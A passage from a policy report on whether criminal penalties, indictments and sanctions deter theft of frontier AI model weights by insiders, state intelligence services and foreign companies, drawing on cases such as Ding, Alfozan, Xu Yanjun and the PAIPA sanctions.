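However, the high range depends on the court accepting that figure. An engineer caught with the weights still on his drive could argue, as Ding did, that the owner kept its model, lost no customers and suffered no loss. Good security strengthens this argument, because a company that catches the thief quickly can prove less damage. The insiders developers are most likely to catch in time might therefore receive the shortest sentences.

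Congress or the Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, could fix this by setting a minimum offence level for copying weights, or by telling judges to treat part of the training cost as the loss. Either change would probably lengthen more sentences than a higher maximum would. It would also make the punishment easier for an engineer to predict.

### Other insiders, and how their employers caught them

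OpenAI staff found a recorder hidden in a conference room on 30 September 2026. Prosecutors say Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, had installed it about two days earlier. OpenAI used its own models to study the device and work out where it came from, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken any model weights, source code or customer data.

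Two days is very fast, but the recorder may not have been his first attempt. In a 23 November filing, prosecutors said his computer held dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI from throughout September, many of which discussed possible trade secrets (The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*).

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, his home country. He is charged only with intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, though one later said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. A judge released him on a $1 million bond, saying there was no "spy story" for now, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No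 spy story’*. Prosecutors have since asked to return him to custody, citing his ties to Saudi Arabia (KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*).

If the allegations are true, high pay did not keep the former OpenAI engineer honest. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that he earned $385,000 a year and received a $2.2 million equity grant when he joined. Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family urged him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia, and that he agreed but would not leave until his shares vested. Unvested shares can give an employee a reason to stay, but one who thinks he can steal undetected can expect to keep the shares too.

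In an older case, Anthony Levandowski downloaded thousands of files from Google's self-driving car project in December 2015, shortly before he resigned. Uber soon acquired his new company. Google's sister company Waymo became suspicious a year later, after a supplier accidentally copied a Waymo employee into an email containing a drawing of an Uber circuit board. Levandowski pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to pay a $95,000 fine and about $756,000 in restitution, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he began his prison term.

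xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, in August 2025. It alleged that he had copied confidential files from his work laptop in July, after selling about $7 million of xAI shares and accepting a job at OpenAI. xAI said it discovered the copying about two weeks later when it reviewed its logs. A judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

The table compares the five cases. The delays run from the first known or alleged theft to the employer's first suspicion, so they are approximate.

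| Insider | What led to discovery | Delay | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding | Alert about an upload, then news of his investor talk | 19 months | 12 months less a day |
| Peter Williams | His employer learned of a leak, then the FBI investigated | More than 2 years | 87 months |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan (alleged) | Staff found the recorder | 2 days for the device; up to a month for the recordings | Awaiting trial; 5-year maximum |
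| Anthony Levandowski | A supplier's misdirected email | 1 year | 18 months, then a pardon |
| Xuechen Li (alleged) | Review of company logs | About 2 weeks | Civil suit; temporary limit on his work |

In every case, the first sign of the theft came from inside the company or was found by luck, and the police acted on what the company told them or already suspected. Williams had a role in his employer's internal investigation of the leak. An insider judging the risk of being caught would have to think mainly about colleagues and the employer's logs.

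These cases show that the present penalties failed to stop several people with a great deal to lose. But we can't tell from them how many employees the law deters, because an engineer who decides not to steal for fear of prison never appears in a court record. The cases also leave out thieves who were never caught.

Prison sentences are often short even when the thief uses the stolen secrets. Peter Kisang Kim, a former Broadcom engineer, consulted stolen files while working for a Chinese start-up and was sentenced to eight months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison For Theft*. But courts can impose much longer terms. Walter Liew, who sold DuPont's method for making a white pigment to Chinese state companies, originally received 15 years.

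China also jails insiders who steal from its own companies. Mondaq's *Huawei Chip Theft Case Verdict Now Final* reports that a Shanghai court convicted 14 people of stealing Wi-Fi chip technology from a Huawei subsidiary. Their leader, who had run one of the subsidiary's chip departments, left in 2021 and hired former colleagues to copy the design. He received six years in prison, a fine of 3 million yuan and a five-year ban from the chip industry. Four others received three to five years, and the remaining nine received suspended sentences.

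An engineer who expects to serve a few months and then return to a well-paid job might fear a ban from the industry more than a longer prison term. But even if American employers refuse to hire a convicted thief, he could still work for a foreign competitor.

### South Korea and Taiwan raised their penalties

South Korea and Taiwan have gone further than the United States in punishing leaks of important technology, largely to protect their chipmakers.

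South Korea already required at least three years in prison for anyone who sent designated "national core technology" abroad. But of the 33 first-instance judgments under the country's industrial technology law in 2021, nearly nine in ten were acquittals or suspended sentences, according to the Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby.

Since July 2024, South Korean sentencing guidelines have recommended up to 18 years in prison for the worst leaks of core technology. A year later, a new law raised the maximum fine for sending such technology abroad from 1.5 billion to 6.5 billion won. It also requires prosecutors to show only that the defendant knew the technology would be used abroad, not that this was his purpose.

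South Korean police counted more cases of technology leaking abroad each year, from 12 in 2022 to 22 in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 33 in 2025. This is weak evidence that the penalties failed, because the police also made technology leaks a priority and companies may have reported more of them. A leak may also take years to reach the police, so some of the 2025 cases probably began before the changes.

The most prominent Korean sentence came in February 2025, when a Seoul court of first instance gave a former Samsung manager seven years in prison for passing memory-chip technology to a Chinese company he had joined in 2016. Because of this delay, the sentence cannot show whether the recent reforms deterred anyone, but it does show that Korean courts could impose long terms before the new law took effect.

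Taiwan amended its National Security Act in 2022 to create an offence of economic espionage involving "national core key technologies". Stealing such technology for a foreign power carries 5 to 12 years in prison and a fine of up to NT$100 million. Taking it for use outside Taiwan carries 3 to 10 years.

The first major test involved TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker. In 2025 its internal monitoring detected unusual access to files about its 2-nanometre process, then its most advanced. Prosecutors alleged that a former employee who had moved to Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment supplier, had persuaded TSMC engineers to share the information so that his new employer could win more orders. They charged three people that August and asked for prison terms of 14, 9 and 7 years.

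The alleged thefts took place after the 2022 law came into force, so the threat of at least three years in prison evidently did not deter everyone. But the company noticed them and prosecutors brought charges within weeks, far faster than in Ding's case. Future Taiwanese engineers will face both heavy penalties and a well-known example of quick detection, so it will be hard to separate the effects of the two.

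### Why insiders steal

*A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) describes two main patterns in 48 American cases. Some insiders took material they had worked on because they felt it was partly theirs, often when they were unhappy and about to change jobs. Others had a larger plan, such as founding a company or helping a foreign one, and sometimes recruited colleagues. Ding resembles the second group, although he seems to have planned badly.

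An employee who believes the work belongs to him may not think of copying it as theft, so the risk of prison may not occur to him. A company can correct this cheaply by telling staff plainly what they may not keep. An employee would also find it harder to see model weights as his own, because a large team made them using a great deal of someone else's computing power.

Many of the insiders in the study stole within a month of leaving, as Li did if xAI's account is accurate. Employers can therefore catch some thefts by checking what departing employees have recently copied. That check would have missed most of Ding's uploads, which he made months before he resigned, and it would not have caught Williams, who stayed in his job while he was selling. Weights are better suited to continuous monitoring, because few employees ever need to move hundreds of gigabytes out of a secure system.

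Monitoring can also deter people if they know about it. *User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse* (D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta, 2009) surveyed 269 computer users at eight companies. Those who knew about their employer's monitoring, security policies and training expected punishment to be harsher or more likely, and this made them less willing to misuse company systems.

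The same survey offers some support for harsher penalties. It found that the expected severity of punishment discouraged misuse more than its expected certainty, the reverse of what most research on ordinary crime suggests. This may be because professionals have more to lose. But the respondents were reacting to hypothetical cases of office misconduct, for which they might expect a reprimand or dismissal, so the finding is only weak evidence of how an engineer would react to a prison sentence of 10 or 20 years.

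Neither kind of deterrence is likely to have much effect on insiders with certain motives. An employee under pressure from a foreign government may fear for relatives more than for himself, and someone who believes powerful models should be public may be willing to go to prison for publishing the weights. Limiting access would work against both because it does not depend on what the employee wants.

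### A longer sentence that courts would impose

For insiders, the case for harsher punishment is stronger if it means longer sentences from judges rather than a higher statutory maximum. In the illustrative calculation for an insider in the United States, the overall chance of punishment was 25.2 per cent, so a thief who expected Ding's sentence if punished would face an average of about three months in prison. If courts imposed the six years that prosecutors wanted for Ding, the average would rise to 18 months. Keeping Ding's actual sentence but raising the chance of detection from 50 to 90 per cent would increase the average to only about five and a half months.

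This comparison starts from a much shorter prison sentence than the earlier one. The National Research Council's doubts were about making long sentences longer, which is different from raising a sentence from one year to six. An engineer weighing a $20 million offer might well find a year in prison acceptable.

Average prison time leaves out much of what an insider fears. Detection can end his career even if a judge is lenient, and it can stop him before he delivers the weights. Among employees who steal for money or a better job, a credible prison term combined with monitoring they know about would probably deter more thefts than either alone. If Congress only raised the maximum prison term and judges kept finding little or no loss, the next engineer in Ding's position could expect much the same sentence.

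## Are state intelligence services deterred?

Courts cannot imprison an intelligence service, and foreign police can seldom arrest its officers. Still, for more than 75 years governments have tried to punish spying on strategic technology with executions, expulsions, indictments and threats of sanctions, some of which had more effect than others.

### The atomic spies

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, worked on the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos and gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of it in 1945. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the bomb in August 1949. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years, the maximum for his offence. He served nine years, then moved to East Germany and went back to nuclear research.

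Fuchs's confession helped the FBI find his courier and then Julius Rosenberg, an American engineer whose ring had passed military electronics and some atomic information to the Soviets. The United States executed Rosenberg and his wife Ethel in June 1953. American law had allowed the death penalty for wartime espionage since 1917, so Rosenberg risked execution when he began spying. He and Fuchs were both committed communists, which may explain why the law did not stop them. The executions came almost four years after the Soviet test, and they did not end recruitment. John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer who needed money, began selling codes to the Soviets in the late 1960s, and his ring lasted until 1985.

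Theodore Hall, another Los Alamos physicist, also gave the Soviets information about the bomb. American codebreakers identified him from Soviet messages, but he did not confess, and prosecutors could not use the messages in court without revealing that the United States could read them. He was never charged. Modern cases raise the same problem. After the United States indicted Chinese hackers in 2014, the law professor Jack Goldsmith wrote that prosecutors would find it hugely difficult to prove the charges without revealing a good deal about American spying on China.

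### The Farewell documents

By the 1970s the Soviet government was running a large programme to collect Western technology. In 1981 and early 1982, Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom the French code-named Farewell, gave French intelligence thousands of pages about it. These included lists of the technology Soviet officials wanted and the names of more than 200 officers collecting technology abroad. An American government paper of 1985 put Soviet requests at about 3,500 a year and estimated that the collectors met roughly a third of them, at least in part.

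Most of the officers had diplomatic immunity, so Western governments expelled them. France sent home 47 Soviet officials in April 1983, and other countries expelled many more. The expulsions hurt the KGB because it could not easily post these trained people to the West again. By American accounts, the CIA also arranged for Soviet buyers to receive faulty parts and designs, which made everything they stole less trustworthy.

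None of this persuaded the Soviet government to give up. It could still use East European intelligence services and Western companies willing to break export rules. The expulsions seem to have worked by stopping the collectors for a time, and they depended on a source inside the KGB who knew the collectors' names.

Punishment can affect an intelligence officer and his recruit differently. William Bell, a radar engineer at Hughes Aircraft, sold documents to Marian Zacharski, a Polish intelligence officer who posed as a businessman in California and had no diplomatic immunity. In 1981 American courts sentenced Bell to eight years in prison and Zacharski to life, but Zacharski went home four years later in a prisoner exchange.

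### The 2014 indictment and the 2015 agreement

In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking Westinghouse, U.S. Steel, Alcoa and other American companies. *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) says this was the first time American prosecutors had publicly accused a foreign state of hacking in criminal charges. The next month, Canadian police arrested Su Bin, a Chinese aerospace businessman, at America's request. He had helped Chinese military hackers choose which files to steal about the C-17 transport plane and the F-35 fighter. Later reporting cited in the paper suggests Chinese officials took his arrest even more seriously than the indictment.

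In April 2015 President Obama added the threat of sanctions by signing an order that let the government freeze the property of people behind serious hacking. That September, a week before Xi Jinping visited Washington, Obama warned that American measures would put "significant strains" on relations with China if the hacking continued. On 25 September the two presidents agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage.

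The pledge was not legally binding, and it did not cover spying for military or political purposes. A government that stole model weights for its own cyber operations could claim to have kept the pledge, but passing the same weights to a national technology company would break it.

Intrusions by suspected Chinese groups fell between 2014 and 2016. The American security company FireEye examined 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Its *Redline Drawn* (2016) counts 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them at American organisations. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* reports that the monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) described this as a 90 per cent fall in two years.

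The agreement cannot have started the decline, because roughly half of it had happened by July 2015. FireEye noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit and thought Chinese officials might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity.

### Why the intrusions fell

American pressure fits the timing well. The decline began in mid-2014, just after prosecutors charged the five officers and Canada arrested Su. FireEye's Kevin Mandia listed the threat of sanctions among several causes that he said "all contributed to a positive result", NDTV reported. If he was right, the threat helped even though the United States had still not imposed sanctions on China for commercial hacking by the end of 2018.

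Xi was also reorganising the Chinese military. His anti-corruption campaign punished officials who used state resources for private gain, probably including some who hacked for their own profit. On the last day of 2015 he put the military's cyber units under a new central force. Both changes could have reduced the number of intrusions even if no Chinese official had cared about an American indictment.

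The third explanation is that the hackers got better at hiding. *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (Goldsmith and Williams, 2018) considers this and Xi's reforms more likely explanations than the agreement. FireEye could count only the intrusions it knew about. Companies often discover an intrusion months after it began, so the figure for May 2016, in a report published that June, was probably too low. But FireEye saw no coordinated change in how the groups worked, and one group used the same tools against chemical companies from mid-2014 to June 2016. This is only weak evidence against a general move to stealthier methods, because the groups that had improved most at hiding would have been the hardest for FireEye to observe.

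Some hackers changed targets. One group that had broken into several American organisations appears to have stopped after 2014, and by 2015 it was breaking into organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan. A spy looking for frontier model weights would have fewer alternatives, because American companies own most of the models worth stealing.

FireEye treated the agreement as one point in a longer series of changes and credited reform, public exposure and American pressure together. Its figures probably can't support a more specific conclusion, because all three were happening at once and it did not publish separate trends for commercial and military targets.

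### The thefts resume

After this lull, American researchers began reporting more Chinese hacking for trade secrets in late 2017 and early 2018. Some thought the work had moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. If so, part of the earlier fall may have been a pause while the ministry took over.

Some hackers did not stop after the pledge. In November 2017, prosecutors unsealed charges against three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security firm, over thefts from Siemens, Moody's and Trimble. Hinck and Maurer date the activity from 2011 to May 2017. The prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government, though outside researchers had linked the firm to the Ministry of State Security. Boyusec disbanded a month later.

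On 20 December 2018, prosecutors charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, whom the South China Morning Post described as alleged members of the hacking group APT10. According to the indictment, the group had worked with the Ministry of State Security and spent 12 years stealing from companies in many countries. It broke into firms that managed other companies' computer systems and reached the customers through those firms. The campaign continued through the months when FireEye's count was lowest, which gives some support to the view that a number of intrusions went unnoticed.

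This time the United States formally accused China of breaking the agreement, and 12 allies publicly condemned China's behaviour. The US government also considered financial sanctions, but the Treasury Secretary blocked them for fear of upsetting trade talks, according to a Washington Post report that Goldsmith and Williams cite. By then Chinese officials had seen the United States threaten sanctions for more than three years without imposing any.

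### How many of the accused were arrested

Hinck and Maurer counted 24 sets of charges over state-linked hacking and online influence campaigns between 2014 and May 2019. Prosecutors accused 93 people, and police had arrested 6 per cent of them. The seven Chinese cases had 24 defendants, and police arrested two of them, Su Bin and Yu Pingan.

Prosecutors have charged many more people since that count ended. In March 2025, for instance, they charged 12 Chinese nationals, most of them employees of the hacking contractor i-Soon, and announced no arrests. When Italy extradited the contract hacker Xu Zewei in April 2026, FDD (2026) still called it rare for a Chinese hacker to appear in an American court.

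The table lists the five arrests that Hinck and Maurer describe and two others. Xu Yanjun is not in their count because he recruited insiders rather than hacking companies himself.

| Person | Role | Place of arrest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nima Golestaneh | Iranian hacker | Turkey | Pleaded guilty; pardoned as part of nuclear negotiations |
| Su Bin | Businessman who guided Chinese military hackers | Canada | Pleaded guilty |
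| Peter Romar | Member of a pro-government Syrian group | Germany | Extradited to face extortion charges |
| Karim Baratov | Criminal who worked for Russian intelligence officers | Canada | 60 months in prison |
| Yu Pingan | Chinese national accused of hacking three companies | United States | Charged in 2017 |
| Xu Yanjun | Chinese intelligence officer | Belgium | 20 years; freed after a third of the term |
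| Xu Zewei | Alleged Chinese contract hacker | Italy | Pleaded not guilty in April 2026 |

Only Xu Yanjun was a serving intelligence officer. Everyone else helped a state from outside its services, or allegedly did.

Even officers who travel may escape arrest. In April 2018 the Netherlands caught four Russian military intelligence officers who had come to spy on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. They carried diplomatic passports, the operation was military, and the United States had no sealed charges ready. The Dutch expelled them, as France had expelled the Soviet officials in 1983.

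### Did the indictments fail?

Goldsmith and Williams called the strategy of indicting Chinese hackers "a magnificent failure" judged by its public aims. They accepted that would-be hackers take exposure and travel restrictions into account, but thought these drawbacks were tiny compared with the billions of dollars that China gained. They also argued that indictments without a stronger response weaken deterrence, because other governments learn from each one that hackers got in, took something valuable and went unpunished. Each indictment may also reveal how American investigators found the hackers.

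Williams repeated the argument for Brookings in 2020, after prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military with hacking the credit agency Equifax. He wrote that the defendants would almost certainly never stand trial. By 2019, officials were saying that Chinese theft had not stopped, according to WJCT's *Charges Against Chinese Hackers Are Now Common. Why Don’t They Deter Cyberattacks?*.

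MIT Technology Review reported that some members of the Obama administration saw FireEye's figures as proof that their approach had worked. Later defenders have claimed less. Hinck and Maurer concede that charges do not seem to hurt foreign governments enough to make them stop. They compare the job to policing organised crime, where constant pressure reduces the gains without ending the business. In *Evolutions in the U.S. Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, Bund (2020) replies to Goldsmith and Williams that the United States now uses indictments for several purposes and addresses audiences other than China's leaders.

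One purpose of indicting state hackers is to publicly identify who was behind an attack. Prosecutors must convince a grand jury or a judge that they have enough evidence, so an indictment is harder to dismiss than a statement from an unnamed official. The APT10 charges gave allied governments something specific to condemn. Companies can also use the technical details in an indictment to look for the same hackers in their own networks.

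Boyusec is an example of disruption, although its staff may have done similar work elsewhere afterward. The 2015 agreement is the best evidence that indictments can add to a government's bargaining power, but Obama had also threatened sanctions.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests, since neither claims that indictments alone have deterred the Chinese government. They disagree mainly about whether the attribution, disruption and bargaining power that indictments can bring justify exposing intelligence methods and appearing weak. A longer maximum sentence would add very little to any of these benefits, because prosecutors can already name hackers in indictments under present law.

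Delay further reduces the benefits of bringing charges for weight theft. In October 2018, prosecutors charged a group of Chinese intelligence officers and hackers with stealing aircraft engine technology between 2010 and 2015. A stolen model would probably be long out of date after such a delay.

Prosecutors may also decide not to bring charges. Chinese intelligence was probably behind the theft of 21.5 million people's records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which came to light in 2015. Hinck and Maurer think the United States brought no charges partly because it regarded the theft as traditional espionage. The United States might view the theft of model weights the same way if a foreign military took them for its own use.

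### Officers, contractors and recruits

The case of Xu Yanjun shows what it takes to punish an intelligence officer and how little of the punishment may last. Xu, a deputy division director at China's Ministry of State Security, had targeted aviation companies since at least 2013, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. He used aliases and front companies, and invited engineers to give talks at Chinese universities. While he took them to dinner, his colleagues searched the computers the engineers had left in their hotel rooms.

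In 2017 Xu approached an engineer at GE Aviation, which made an engine fan that no competitor had managed to copy. After the engineer returned from China, FBI agents took over the correspondence, posing as him. With GE's cooperation, they sent Xu a two-page document, and he asked for a list of the files on the engineer's company computer. He then agreed to meet in Belgium, where police arrested him on 1 April 2018. He had brought cash and photographs of the engineer.

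A judge sentenced Xu to 20 years in November 2022, and an appeal court upheld the sentence. Two years later President Biden granted him clemency, having decided it was "in the national interest" for him not to serve the full term (Justice Department, *Executive Grant of Clemency*, 2024). The Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal* reports that China released three Americans in return. Xu's government, like Zacharski's, wanted him back, and he was released after about six years and eight months in custody, a third of his sentence.

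A longer sentence would probably not have changed that. It might have made Xu more valuable in a negotiation, and it could encourage a government to detain foreigners to exchange later. Xu's arrest may have deterred other officers more than his sentence did, because it showed them that a promising recruit could be an FBI agent. An officer approaching an engineer at an AI company would face the same risk.

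Recruits cannot rely on being exchanged. Ji Chaoqun, whom Xu had directed in Chicago, was sentenced to eight years but did go home in the same deal, ABC7 Chicago reported. However, Ji was a Chinese citizen whom the ministry had formally registered as an agent. An American engineer who sold weights to the ministry would be more like William Bell, and it is hard to see why Beijing would give up a prisoner for someone it no longer needed.

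Contractors who hack for intelligence services can sometimes be arrested. China's security services hire private companies to do much of their hacking, which hides the government's role. The Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy* alleges that Xu Zewei worked for one of these companies and took orders from the Ministry of State Security's Shanghai bureau. It alleges that he reported breaking into a Texas university in February 2020, and that three days later an officer told him which COVID-19 researchers' mailboxes to open. Italian police arrested Xu in Milan in July 2025, but the officer and Xu's co-defendant, Zhang Yu, stayed out of reach. Xu says the police detained the wrong man, according to Cluley's *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges* (2026).

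An FBI official said other contractors "face the same risk", which is true of those who travel. A contractor who stays in China gives up foreign holidays and jobs, and perhaps the chance to educate his children abroad. That is a real loss, but a much smaller one than prison. More sealed indictments and faster extradition would raise the risk. Short sentences are not what keeps it low, since the three wire fraud charges against Xu already carry up to 20 years each.

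Contractors work for profit, so a greater risk of arrest should make them ask for more money or turn down some American targets. The ministry could respond by using its own officers or by paying contractors more, and it could easily afford much higher fees for frontier weights. The threat of arrest would matter more if breaking into a well-defended AI company took rare skills, because the few people who had them could probably also get good legal jobs.

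### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most direct evidence would come from inside the services, as the Farewell documents did in 1981. Similar records from China could show whether anyone cancelled an operation because of an indictment or a threat of sanctions. American intelligence agencies may already have some such evidence, but have good reasons not to publish it.

Outside researchers could update the counts for 2014–2016 with every intrusion that companies discovered later, to test whether the hackers had really stopped or only hidden themselves better. They could then separate thefts that the 2015 pledge covered from ordinary military and political spying. American pressure would be a more convincing explanation if only commercial theft fell, and the military reorganisation would be more convincing if both fell together.

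The best evidence of whether contractors are deterred would be the prices they charge. In 2024, someone leaked internal files from the contractor i-Soon, including employees' conversations and contract details. Similar files from before and after Xu Zewei's arrest in July 2025 might show whether it made hackers raise their prices, refuse jobs against American targets or cancel trips to Europe.

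## Can sanctions and import bans reach foreign companies that profit?

A company that runs stolen weights in Beijing is about as hard to prosecute as an intelligence officer who stays there. But it may have customers, investors and suppliers abroad, and the US government can restrict its business with them without arresting anyone. The government's four main tools are sanctions under PAIPA, the Entity List, import bans under Section 337 of the Tariff Act, and bans on federal purchases.

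| Tool | Who starts it | What they must show | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIPA sanctions | The president, in practice through the State Department | The company knowingly took part in, supported or benefited from a significant theft that threatens the United States | At least five things from a list of twelve, such as bank transfers and American investment |
| Entity List | A committee of government departments, led by Commerce | Reasonable cause to believe the company acts, or may act, against US security or foreign policy interests | American goods, software and technology, unless Commerce grants a licence |
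| Section 337 | Usually the owner of the secret | Misappropriation, imports, and injury or a threat of injury to an American industry | The American market for the goods |
| Procurement ban | A federal council recommends it, and the homeland security, defence or intelligence chief orders it | A risk to government supply chains, with no need to show theft | Federal customers |

None of these tools pays the victim compensation.

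### How PAIPA works

Under PAIPA, the president must report to Congress every year on foreign people and companies behind significant thefts of American trade secrets. According to the text of the law on govinfo, the theft must have happened on or after 5 January 2023 and must have contributed to, or be reasonably likely to lead to, a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability. Officials can decide that a case meets these conditions without going to court.

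The president can name a company for sanctions if it knowingly took part in the theft or benefited from it. The law treats a company as knowing what it should have known, so a laboratory that bought frontier weights from a stranger would struggle to claim it didn't know they were stolen. The president can also name anyone who gave the theft significant financial, material or technological support, companies that the culprits own or control, and the chief executives and directors of the companies involved.

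He must then choose at least five of twelve measures for each company. The measures include freezing its American property, putting it on the Entity List, blocking its bank transfers and currency dealings, stopping American banks from lending it more than $10 million a year, and forbidding Americans to buy significant amounts of its shares or debt. For an individual, he must freeze the person's American property and refuse them entry to the country.

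These duties apply only after the president has named someone, and he can waive the sanctions if he decides that this is in the national interest and gives Congress his reasons. He cannot use PAIPA to ban imports of a company's goods. The law also expires in January 2030. Google took 19 months to question Linwei Ding about his uploads. With a similar delay, a theft committed after mid-2028 would be discovered only after PAIPA had expired, unless Congress renews it.

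### PAIPA's first two uses

The State Department first used PAIPA on 24 February 2026, the day a judge sentenced Peter Williams. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) identifies the targets as Operation Zero, the St Petersburg broker that bought Williams's stolen hacking tools; its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk; and a company he had set up in the United Arab Emirates. The sanctions froze both companies' American property and cut them off from large American loans, American investment, and bank and currency transactions within US jurisdiction.

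The Treasury sanctioned the same three on the same day under an executive order on malicious hacking, which already allowed it to freeze their property and forbid Americans to deal with them. PAIPA therefore probably added little to what they lost. Steptoe's *The Trump Administration Targets Trade Secret Theft* points out that PAIPA applies however the thief got the secret, so it could matter more in a theft without hacking. If a foreign laboratory paid an engineer to carry weights out on a drive, PAIPA would clearly cover the theft, while the hacking order might not.

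The second use came on 19 October 2026, against five entities connected to Ding. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) names them as Zhisuan, which Ding founded; the start-up investor MiraclePlus; two MiraclePlus funds; and a company that one of the funds owns. The Treasury put them on a list it normally uses for selected restrictions short of a full asset freeze, but The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026) reports that the measures may include freezing American assets.

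PAIPA could cover only what Ding took from January 2023 onwards, although he began copying files in May 2022. The State Department did not need to show that he meant to help the Chinese government, the point on which the espionage charges had failed. It did need to find a significant threat to the United States, and it found one even though the trial judge had called the theft "feeble". Officials may have had evidence that the judge did not, but the case suggests that they set a low threshold.

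Steptoe notes that the Treasury has been able since 2015 to sanction people for stealing trade secrets by hacking, but that earlier administrations seldom used this power or PAIPA. One likely reason is diplomacy, since in 2018 the Treasury Secretary reportedly blocked sanctions over Chinese hacking to protect trade talks. Another is PAIPA's start date, because thefts take time to discover, and prosecutors did not charge Ding until March 2024. The president also faces no obvious penalty if he names nobody.

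Evidence may have been the largest obstacle. Both uses followed the conviction of an insider, so officials could rely on facts that prosecutors had already established or made public. It would be harder to act on an intrusion by hackers whom nobody has arrested. Officials might have to reveal how they traced the stolen weights to a company, or ask foreign governments and banks to trust a finding they could not check.

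### What sanctioning an investor adds

MiraclePlus gives money and training to young Chinese companies. Lu Qi, a former Microsoft executive, set it up after Y Combinator, the American start-up programme, abandoned its Chinese branch. The State Department says Ding applied to MiraclePlus on behalf of Zhisuan and promoted his knowledge of Google's technology, and that MiraclePlus provided early finance. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan. In a statement reported by The Straits Times, it said nobody had contacted it before the sanctions and that it was trying to have them lifted.

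Zhisuan was a small start-up and probably had little to lose in the United States. MiraclePlus has more at stake because it has backed some of China's most promising technology companies, including the AI company SiliconFlow and the robot maker AgiBot, both of which are considering listings in Hong Kong. Banks that help a company sell shares check its major shareholders, so a sanctioned investor could cause problems for companies that had nothing to do with Ding. The Treasury gave Americans until 19 January 2027 to wind down dealings with the other four entities but gave no such period for Zhisuan, according to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026).

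Punishing investors could stop some thieves before they build anything. An engineer who leaves with a copy of the weights still needs funding for chips, and an investor who fears losing access to American money has a reason to ask where the model came from. The threat would deter established laboratories less, because they can use their own revenue or turn to Chinese investors who don't need American partners.

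Investors might also refuse to back honest engineers. Former Google engineers are valuable partly because they know Google's technology, and much of that knowledge may be ordinary professional skill. The State Department could reduce this problem by publishing what it thinks MiraclePlus knew about the stolen files and when. Other investors would then have a better idea of what to check.

### The Entity List and Fujian Jinhua

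Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, vote on additions to the Entity List. They can add a company by majority vote, without a trial, but must vote unanimously to remove one. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chinese Companies Added to the US Blacklist in 2025* (2025) explains that exporters must apply for a licence to sell to a listed company and may often be refused, but that some sales can continue and the company can appeal. A listing does not freeze the company's property or stop Americans from buying its products.

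A Commerce listing can still be devastating. In 2018 Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese company, was preparing to make memory chips in a new factory that cost more than $5 billion. It was paying the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC to develop the technology. UMC had hired engineers from the Taiwanese arm of Micron, an American memory-chip company, and some of them brought Micron's files with them. On 29 October Commerce announced Jinhua's listing. Three days later, prosecutors unsealed charges against Jinhua and UMC over secrets they valued at up to $8.75 billion.

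American equipment suppliers withdrew their engineers within days, UMC suspended its work, and Jinhua could not start mass production as planned. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. Jinhua went to trial, and in February 2024 a judge acquitted it for lack of evidence. Jinhua stayed on the list after the acquittal because Commerce had never had to prove a theft. Commerce said it listed Jinhua because the company's production threatened American suppliers of chips for military systems.

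Jinhua's case suggests that the government can hurt a foreign company quickly and severely. The listing took effect more than five years before the verdict and cost Jinhua far more than a fine like UMC's would have. But officials crippled the company over conduct that prosecutors then failed to prove, and a laboratory wrongly suspected of running stolen weights could suffer in the same way.

However, Jinhua was unusually vulnerable because a new chip factory needs its equipment suppliers to install, adjust and maintain its machines. A laboratory with enough chips already in its data centre can load a stolen model without the chipmaker's help.

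### Import bans and the TianRui wheels

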